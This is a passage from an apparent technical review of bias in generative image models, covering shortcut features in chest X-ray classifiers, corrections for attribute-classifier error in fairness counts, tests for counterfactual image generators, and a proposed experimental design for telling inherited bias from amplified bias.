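DeGrave and colleagues also found that their classifiers reliably assigned the translated images to the target class, and inferred that the CycleGANs had altered most of the features the classifiers used. That conclusion doesn't follow, because one strong feature can be enough to change a classifier's output, and the markers evidently had an enormous effect.

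Perfect confounding is also the easiest kind to detect with a translator. If every positive image has a certain marker style and no negative image does, the translator has to add it every time it turns a negative image into a positive one. If a mark is only 5 percentage points more common among positive images, a translator that makes as few changes as possible needs to add it to only 5 images in 100. The chance of seeing at least one example among $n$ translations is then $1 - 0.95^n$, which is about 51% for 14 images and doesn't reach 95% until 59. Janizek similarly warned that problems with a classifier may become clear only after looking at many X-rays.

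### Differences between racial groups

Earlier research had found that networks could identify a patient's recorded race from a chest X-ray with an AUC of 0.99, but had not established which features they used. So when Liang, Ni and Balakrishnan (2023) studied race in *Visualizing chest X-ray dataset biases using GANs*, nobody knew in advance what to look for.

Liang and colleagues trained a StyleGAN2 on 164,548 X-rays from CheXpert, the public collection that Kumar and colleagues used for their images of medical devices. They found the generator's codes for a sample of real X-rays, fitted a flat boundary between the codes of two racial groups, and moved codes across it. Moving between white and Black patients changed the shape of the shoulder bones and right lung and made the lungs more opaque. Moving between Asian and white patients changed the shape of the whole chest and made it larger.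 Such widespread changes may explain why blocking out small regions made little difference to the networks in the earlier research.

To check the method, the researchers applied it to cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart), and the heart grew in the images as expected. This shows the method can find a known difference, but for race they give only a few example sequences and no measurements from real X-rays. They also discarded images whose reconstructions a race classifier mislabelled, which could exaggerate the differences by leaving only typical examples.

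A direction between two groups can also capture any other difference between them, as with makeup and beards in the face images Denton and colleagues studied. If one group of patients at the hospital was older or sicker, opaque lungs could reflect age or illness. Comparing lung opacity between the groups in real patients of similar age and health would help separate these explanations.

### DiffChest

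Han, Žigutytė and colleagues (2023), in *Reconstruction of Patient-Specific Confounders in AI-Based Radiologic Image Interpretation Using Generative Pretraining*, followed up their generated images with counts from real ones. Their model, DiffChest, is a diffusion model trained on about 500,000 chest X-rays from the United States and Spain. An encoder turns an X-ray into a code $z$ of 512 numbers, and a simple classifier reads diagnoses from that code. To show what a diagnosis looks like to the classifier, the researchers move the code along the classifier's weights $w$ for that diagnosis and redraw the image:

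$$z^* = z + 0.3\,w$$

A radiologist looked for features that appeared alongside the requested disease, including wires that hold the breastbone together after surgery, heart-monitoring cables, catheters and drainage tubes. Three radiologists then checked 303 real X-rays for the same features. They found at least one treatment-related feature in 100% of X-rays showing an artificial heart valve, 42% of those with fluid around the lungs, 17% of those with a collapsed lung and 13% of those with an enlarged heart. The radiologists agreed closely, with kappa scores of 0.73 to 1 (1 is perfect agreement).

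These counts show that the features exist in real X-rays but not that they are more common with the disease, because the percentages cover only X-rays with each diagnosis. If 13% of all patients had surgical wires or monitoring cables, the 13% reported for an enlarged heart would show no association. The features counted for heart failure, found in 82% of X-rays with that diagnosis, also include an enlarged heart, which is not a treatment. Counting the same features in patients without each disease would have made the comparison much stronger.

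For features related to other diseases, the shares ranged from 22% to 67%, but agreement between the radiologists was mostly lower. Such features may also be real consequences of the disease, so it wouldn't necessarily be a mistake for a classifier to use them.

### RoentMod

The generator's own bias is easier to see in tests of RoentMod, which edits chest X-rays from text instructions. Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2025) built it by combining an existing diffusion model for X-rays with an image editor, without further training. They took 100 X-rays with no recorded disease and asked it to add each of eight conditions in turn.

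A radiologist and a trainee judged 93% of the 800 edited X-rays realistic. Six of the conditions appeared in 89% to 99% of the images that should have shown them, but emphysema appeared in only 76% and lung nodules in 70%. The first version of the study had no real X-rays for comparison. In the 2026 journal version, Cooke and colleagues mixed real and edited images, and the readers judged 97% of the edited ones realistic.

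RoentMod also added unrequested diseases. An enlarged heart appeared in 92% of the images meant to show pulmonary edema (fluid in the lungs) and in 35% to 50% of those for each of the other conditions. The link with edema makes medical sense because heart trouble often causes it. Enlarging the heart so often for a hernia or a lung mass is harder to justify, and Cooke and colleagues acknowledge that some conditions appeared together more often than they should have.

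This complicates Cooke and colleagues' test of four existing classifiers. Adding one disease to a healthy X-ray raised the predicted probability of all the others, which they took as evidence that the classifiers use one disease as a shortcut for another. But if RoentMod enlarges the heart while adding pneumonia, a classifier that reports an enlarged heart is correct. The conclusion is more convincing for pairs of diseases that RoentMod rarely drew together, although they note that edits may contain changes too subtle for readers to see. Passing a healthy X-ray through RoentMod without adding a disease would help measure the effect of those changes.

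The researchers also trained a classifier on the edited images, using labels that accounted for other conditions RoentMod tended to add. For example, edema appeared in 46% of the images meant to show an enlarged heart, so they could label such images with a 0.46 probability of edema instead of assuming it was absent. On X-rays from the hospital that supplied the real training images, this classifier's AUC for edema was 0.90, compared with 0.77 for one trained only on those real images. On X-rays from a Spanish hospital, accuracy improved for five of the six conditions tested.

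### Examining a dataset with a biased generator

When a biased translator adds a pacemaker to a healthy X-ray, the result may mislead readers about what the classifier relies on. It is still a useful clue about the dataset, because another classifier trained on those X-rays might learn to treat pacemakers as a sign of disease.

This defence of biased generators assumes that they inherit the associations in their data, which Mikołajczyk and colleagues' GANs often did not do. Someone who studied only the GANs' output would have concluded that rulers usually accompany benign lesions, when the opposite was true in the real photographs, and would have missed most of the rare artefacts. A feature that a generator adds is therefore a good reason to inspect the real images, but a feature's absence from the output is weak evidence that the dataset lacks it.

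Counting a suspicious feature in real images from both classes can settle whether it is more common in one of them. The generator helps by suggesting which features to count, but other methods can do this too. In the 2020 paper that introduced counterfactual bias insertion, grouping real photographs together with maps of the regions that affected the classifier revealed the black frames.

Generators are probably most useful for differences that are hard to mark on a map, such as the shape of the chest. Interpreting these differences takes knowledge that engineers may lack. *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (2023) describes a panel of technical, medical and social experts who reviewed changes that StylEx generated for classifiers of eye photographs and chest X-rays. The panel found associations that technical or clinical experts would have been unlikely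 to identify alone.

In *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation*, Weng, Pegios and colleagues (2023) use a diffusion model to test whether a classifier relies on a suspected shortcut, such as a pacemaker, a chest drain or a ruler. The model adds or removes the object while leaving the disease unchanged, and they measure how much the classifier's output changes. This form of bias insertion can test objects that are difficult to paste in or erase by hand.

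To check the method, the researchers prepared training sets in which 50%, 75% or 100% of the positive images contained the shortcut. If the test works, classifiers should react more strongly to the shortcut when more of the positive images they were trained on contained it. The generator could still change the disease along with the pacemaker, so at each step the method compares the edited image with the original and restores the regions that have barely changed. This suits a pacemaker because it occupies a small area, but it would do little to prevent unwanted changes when the suspected shortcut is the size of the chest.

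## How far the measurements can be trusted

The researchers in these cases measured bias in five main ways, and each leaves something open.

| Design | What it can show | What it leaves open | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vary the composition of the training set | Whether the training data cause the change | Whether the result holds for datasets that nobody has altered | Cohen and colleagues' brain scans |
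| Count attributes in the outputs | Whether the outputs as a group are more lopsided than the data | Which images changed | Maluleke and colleagues' faces |
| Compare each input with its output | Which people or scans changed, and how | Why they changed | Tanjim and colleagues' glasses |
| Insert a feature into real images | Whether a classifier responds to that feature | Whether a generator tends to add it | DeGrave and colleagues' X-ray markers |
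| Ask human annotators | Changes that nobody trained a classifier to detect | Changes too subtle to see | Jain and colleagues' professors |

Total counts can miss an image translation model's mistakes. If the model adds tumours to ten scans and removes them from ten others, the number of scans showing tumours stays the same, although 20 patients have inaccurate scans. Comparing each input with its output would reveal all 20 errors, but not whether the training data caused them. Showing that requires training several models that differ only in their training data.

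Human annotators are slow and expensive, so most large counts rely on an attribute classifier. Its errors are the main weakness in the evidence.

### How classifier errors distort a count

A classifier's sensitivity $s$ is the share of images with an attribute that it detects. Its specificity $c$ is the share of images without the attribute that it labels correctly. If the true share is $p$, the measured share is

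$$m = s\,p + (1-c)(1-p)$$

With $s = c = 0.8$, a true share of 10% gives a reading of 0.08 + 0.18, or 26%. A true share of 30% gives 38%, so a difference of 20 percentage points looks like 12. Solving for $p$ gives the correction:

$$p = \frac{m - (1-c)}{s + c - 1}$$

For the two readings above, this gives (0.26 − 0.2)/0.6 = 0.1 and (0.38 − 0.2)/0.6 = 0.3, which are the correct values. The denominator is also the factor by which the classifier shrinks any difference between two sets of images.

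If human labels show that 10% of the training faces have glasses and a GAN copies that share exactly, the classifier would report glasses on 26% of the outputs, so the GAN would seem to have reduced the imbalance. Running the classifier on both the training faces and the outputs avoids this mistake but still understates any real change. Cohen and colleagues' tumour classifier was right on 80% of scans. If it was equally accurate on both classes, a translator that erased every tumour would still have appeared to leave tumours in 20% of its outputs.

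With more than two groups, such as FairFace's seven, the first formula becomes a set of equations, $m = Ap$. Each entry $A_{ij}$ is the share of group $j$ that the classifier puts in group $i$, and solving the equations for $p$ gives the corrected shares.

### The size of the error in practice

In *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models*, Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung (2023) measured this distortion by comparing the answers of four classifiers with labels from paid workers. The workers labeled about 9,000 faces from each of two generators, StyleGAN2 and the newer StyleSwin, both trained on CelebA-HQ. They labeled 64.2% of StyleGAN2's faces as women.

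| Classifier | Women recognised | Men recognised | Share of women, measured | Share of women, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 94.7% | 98.3% | 61.0% | 63.8% |
| MobileNetV2 | 93.8% | 97.5% | 60.7% | 63.7% |
| ResNet-34 | 93.2% | 97.6% | 59.6% | 63.4% |
| VGG-16 | 80.1% | 91.9% | 53.2% | 63.6% |

Across both generators and two attributes, gender and black hair, the uncorrected figures were wrong by 5% to 17% of the true share. The largest error was 11 percentage points. Teo and colleagues then applied the formula above to the average of 30 batches of 400 images, and the corrected figures were wrong by at most 2%.

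Errors of this size can change whether a GAN appears to amplify bias. CelebA-HQ is about 63% women. ResNet-18's uncorrected estimate of 61.0% for StyleGAN2's faces suggests that the GAN slightly reduced the female majority, while the workers' estimate of 64.2% suggests a slight increase. That increase is about the size of the sampling error for 9,000 faces, so the classifier's error was larger than any change the GAN clearly made.

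A classifier with high average accuracy can still misestimate the share of women in a set of images. CLIP, a general model that matches images with text, had an average accuracy of 98.7% on gender, but it put the share of women in a set of Stable Diffusion portraits at 20.3% when the true share was 18.6%. It mistook only about 2.5% of men for women, but because men made up most of the set, these errors were enough to inflate the measured share of women.

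Testing a classifier on balanced images can hide how much it distorts the measurement, because its errors in the two directions may cancel. Teo and colleagues mixed real photographs in known proportions and found that a black-hair classifier with 88% accuracy measured a true share of 50% correctly but measured a share of 90% as 80.3%. Calibration, which adjusts a classifier's confidence to match how often it is right, didn't help much. Its most common form never changes which side of the cut-off an image falls on, so the count stays the same.

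The correction depends on accurate error rates, especially when the attribute is rare. In the first example above, suppose the specificity was really 0.83 instead of 0.8. A reading of 26% would then mean a true share of 14% instead of 10%. The same mistake about sensitivity would change the answer by only half a percentage point. Teo and colleagues' confidence intervals treat the error rates as exact, which makes them too narrow. For ResNet-34, the corrected interval of 62.8% to 63.8% does not include the true share, 64.2%.

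Teo and colleagues argue that these errors cast doubt on earlier claims of fairer generators, since some of the reported improvements were under 1%. But if a classifier makes the same errors on two generators, it shrinks the measured difference between them without reversing it. When they re-measured one method for making generators fairer, it reduced the majority gender's share by 4.7 points before correction and 4.8 after. Sampling error is a better reason to doubt the smallest improvements.

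### Classifiers with the same bias as the generator

A classifier trained on the same skewed data as the translator may have learned the same shortcut and count a failed edit as a success, as with StarGAN's recoloured digits. Correcting the count for the classifier's error rates would not help, because those rates are usually measured on held-out images with the same skew. A classifier that used only colour would be right on 99.5% of the held-out digits, so the correction would barely change its count.

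The shortcut can also make good edits look bad. In *Measuring axiomatic soundness of counterfactual image models*, Monteiro, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) edited handwritten digits and scored the results with two sets of classifiers. One set was trained on digits in random colours, and the other on digits whose colour always depended on the digit. When the edit changed the digit, the first set recognised the requested digit in 95% to 99% of images, depending on the model, and the second set in only 44% to 58%. The test digits had random colours, so classifiers that relied on colour often misread them.

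Classifiers were more accurate when the training data included even a few exceptions to the correlation between colour and digit. When 1% of the training digits had a random colour, a classifier reached 90.7% accuracy on real test digits, compared with 99.2% for one trained without the correlation. Resampling the training digits to make colour and digit independent raised accuracy from 90.7% to 96.7%. Monteiro and colleagues also found that biased classifiers changed a model's rank by less than one place on average, so such classifiers may still be good enough for choosing between models, though they are less suitable for measuring how biased a model is.

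### Classifiers that meet unfamiliar images

Generated images may also be blurrier or stranger than the photographs a classifier trained on, so its errors may not cancel out when generated images are compared with real ones. For a rare attribute, even a small difference in error rates can make the comparison misleading. The fall of 0.7 percentage points that Tan and colleagues found in the share of Black faces could come from a change of less than one point in how often the classifier labels other faces as Black.

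Teo and colleagues found that their classifiers' accuracy on each class stayed within about two percentage points when they moved from real photographs to faces generated by StyleGAN2 and StyleSwin. Using error rates measured on the generated faces improved the corrected gender figures only slightly. But both generators make sharp, realistic faces, so this finding may not apply to DCGAN's blurry professors or a face enlarged from 16 × 16 pixels. A corrected share below zero is one warning sign that the error rates don't fit the images. With a specificity of 0.8, for example, any reading under 20% would produce a negative share.

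People can misread unfamiliar images too. If blur alone explained the drop in feminine faces that Jain and colleagues counted, the workers would have missed at least two thirds of DCGAN's feminine faces, and more if they also mistook some masculine faces for feminine ones. That would be a very high error rate, though a lower one could explain part of the drop.

Zhang and colleagues ruled out some other explanations for the shifts they measured. Random samples of 10,000 real photographs differed much less from the full held-back set than generated images did, so sampling error was not the main cause. They also trained the diffusion model from three random starting points, and each attribute's share generally settled at the same value. Their classifiers averaged 91.7% accuracy on CelebA. If that figure applied equally to images with and without each attribute, the true shifts would be about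 1.2 times the measured ones.

### Tests for counterfactual images

Counterfactual images need other tests, since nobody can photograph the correct answer. Monteiro and colleagues derived three from mathematical rules that hold in every causal model. Let $f(x, a, a^*)$ be the image a model produces when it changes the attributes of image $x$ from $a$ to $a^*$. In the notation of *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction* (2025), slightly simplified, the tests are

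$$\text{composition} = \|x - f(x, a, a)\|_1$$

$$\text{reversibility} = \|x - f(f(x, a, a^*), a^*, a)\|_1$$

$$\text{effectiveness} = L_k\big(a^*_k,\; \hat{a}_k(f(x, a, a^*))\big)$$

where $\hat{a}_k$ is a classifier's reading of attribute $k$ and $L_k$ measures how far it is from the intended value.

- **Composition** tests whether the model returns the same image when asked to change nothing. It has nothing to do with the composition of a dataset.
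- **Reversibility** tests whether undoing an edit restores the original.
- **Effectiveness** tests whether the edited image has the intended attributes.
- **Minimality**, a later addition, tests whether the edit changed anything it should have left alone. The usual measure is counterfactual latent divergence (CLD), which compares images by their internal codes. As *Causal-Adapter* explains, the edited image should move away from its old class, but no farther than real images of the new class.

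A useless model can do well on some of these tests. In Monteiro and colleagues' experiment, a model that returned every digit unchanged had perfect composition and reversibility, but only 10.5% of its outputs showed the requested digit. A variational autoencoder (VAE) that ignored the input and generated a new digit scored 97.1% on effectiveness, but its composition error was three times that of the same VAE used normally. *Counterfactual Generative Modeling with Variational Causal Inference* (2024) therefore argues that the three tests can't show which of two models is better unless one scores better on all of them.

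Some tests also don't suit every model. The reversibility test assumes an edit has only one correct result, which is rarely certain for real photographs. Xia and colleagues, who proposed separate guidance strengths for different attributes, left out the composition test because they consider it ill-defined for guided diffusion models.

### How GANs scored

On digits in random colours, Monteiro and colleagues' GAN had the lowest composition error of the trained models, at 4.9 against 6.0 to 6.9 for three VAEs. The researchers had added a composition term to its loss, because ordinary GAN training does not require the model to preserve its input. The GAN was the least reliable at changing the digit, succeeding 94.3% of the time against 97.2% to 99.5% for the VAEs. On computer-drawn 3D shapes, it had a higher composition error than a VAE, at 5.1 against 1.6.

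GANs did worse in a larger comparison, *Benchmarking Counterfactual Image Generation* (Melistas, Spyrou and colleagues, 2024). The comparison included a hierarchical VAE, which stores an image in many layers of codes. Lower scores are better for FID, CLD, volume error and LPIPS, a learned measure of how different two images look.

| Test | VAE | Hierarchical VAE | GAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits: correct digit after changing it | 77.5% | 97.2% | 45.1% |
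| Faces: composition (LPIPS) | 0.282 | 0.122 | 0.276 |
| Faces: gender after editing gender (F1) | 0.909 | 0.949 | 0.982 |
| Faces: age after editing gender (F1) | 0.782 | 0.893 | 0.710 |
| Faces: realism (FID) | 59.4 | 35.7 | 27.9 |
| Faces: minimality (CLD) | 0.299 | 0.305 | 0.304 |
| Brain scans: composition (LPIPS) | 0.306 | 0.101 | 0.268 |
| Brain scans: error in ventricle volume after editing it | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.22 |

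The GAN made the most realistic faces and was best at changing gender, but its faces were the least likely to be classified as the correct age afterwards. It may have learned a link between gender and age from CelebA and changed both. But the age score can't confirm this, because the age classifier was also trained on CelebA and may have predicted a different age only because the gender had changed.

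Part of the hierarchical VAE's lead comes from its design. It produces an edited image by rescaling the original's pixels, whereas the GAN redraws the whole image from a code. On faces, the hierarchical VAE's edits at first didn't show the requested attributes. To fix this, Melistas and colleagues added a training step from *High Fidelity Image Counterfactuals with Probabilistic Causal Models* (2023) that uses classifiers to train the model to make the requested changes. A similar step exaggerated disease in the edited chest X-rays described earlier, so a good effectiveness score may come with side effects.

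The results are also weak evidence about GANs in general. The face GAN was Dash and colleagues' ImageCFGen. Melistas and colleagues could not get that design to train properly on digits or brain scans, so they used different GANs for those. None of the GANs tested was a CycleGAN or a StarGAN.

### Which tests would catch an inherited bias

The composition test would not detect the earlier problem of a translator adding a medical device when it makes a healthy X-ray look sick, because the test doesn't involve an edit. It could detect that pSp drops glasses, since pSp does this even when it only has to reproduce a face. But that would require a separate score for people with glasses, who make up too few of the faces to affect the average much.

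A reversibility test would miss the device if the return edit removed it. CycleGAN is trained on this same round trip and can pass the test by hiding information in the edited image. Compressing that image as a JPEG before the return edit would make this harder.

If researchers measured effectiveness only for the disease, they would miss changes to a device that is correlated with the disease in the training data. They also have to measure attributes that should have stayed the same, using classifiers trained on data where device and disease are unrelated. Jung and colleagues do this for digits and faces with their signal and bias losses. The method works only for features that someone has labelled.

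CLD may also miss the device, because real sick patients often have one and the edited image would resemble theirs. In Melistas and colleagues' table, three very different face models had nearly identical CLD scores. The bias could even improve FID scores, because a set of edited images is more like the real sick set when it contains as many devices.

A stricter version of composition looks more promising. *Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport* (2025) suggests comparing edits made one at a time with the same edits made together. Monteiro and colleagues also proved that the order of independent edits should not matter. Suppose a translator turns digits green whenever someone asks for a 1. Asking for a 1 and then for blue gives a blue digit, but reversing the order gives a green digit. Comparing the two images reveals the bias without a classifier, but only if the translator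 can edit both features.

### A minimum design for translation

To separate inheritance from amplification, an experiment needs to compare three shares of the attribute: in the inputs, in the target training set and in the outputs. One can combine them as

$$r = \frac{p_{\text{in}} - p_{\text{out}}}{p_{\text{in}} - p_{\text{target}}}$$

The value of $r$ is 0 if the translator preserves the input share, 1 if the outputs match the target share, and above 1 if they go past it. In the earlier example, 50 of 100 scans have tumours and the target share is 20%. If 20 scans have tumours after translation, $r$ is 1, and if only 7 do, it is 1.4. Amplification can't be detected when the target share is 0% or 100%, because the outputs can't go past it.

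The experiment would need at least these steps:

1. Train translators on three or more target sets of the same size, with shares such as 20%, 50% and 80%. Keep the source set the same, and have one target set match it, to show how many errors occur without a mismatch.
2. Train each translator several times from different random starting points.
3. Give every translator the same new test images, with the attribute as common as in the source set.
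4. Count additions and removals separately, so that they can't cancel out.
5. Have people label a sample of each translator's outputs, and use those labels to correct the classifier's counts.

Cohen and colleagues came close to this by using training data with 11 different shares of tumour images, but they trained each translator only once and did not correct the classifier's labels.

A weak classifier also increases the number of images needed. Measuring a true share of 20% to within 5 points, with 95% confidence, takes about 250 images if the labels are perfect. If the classifier's sensitivity and specificity are both 0.8, it takes about 930, even when those rates are known exactly.

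A similar design would test for a spurious correlation. The researchers would vary how often the device accompanies the disease, keep the overall number of each the same, and test on patients with every combination of the two. Suppose 90% of the sick patients in the target set have a device, and the translator makes healthy patients look sick. If 90% of its outputs show a device, it has inherited the correlation, and if 99% do, it has amplified it.
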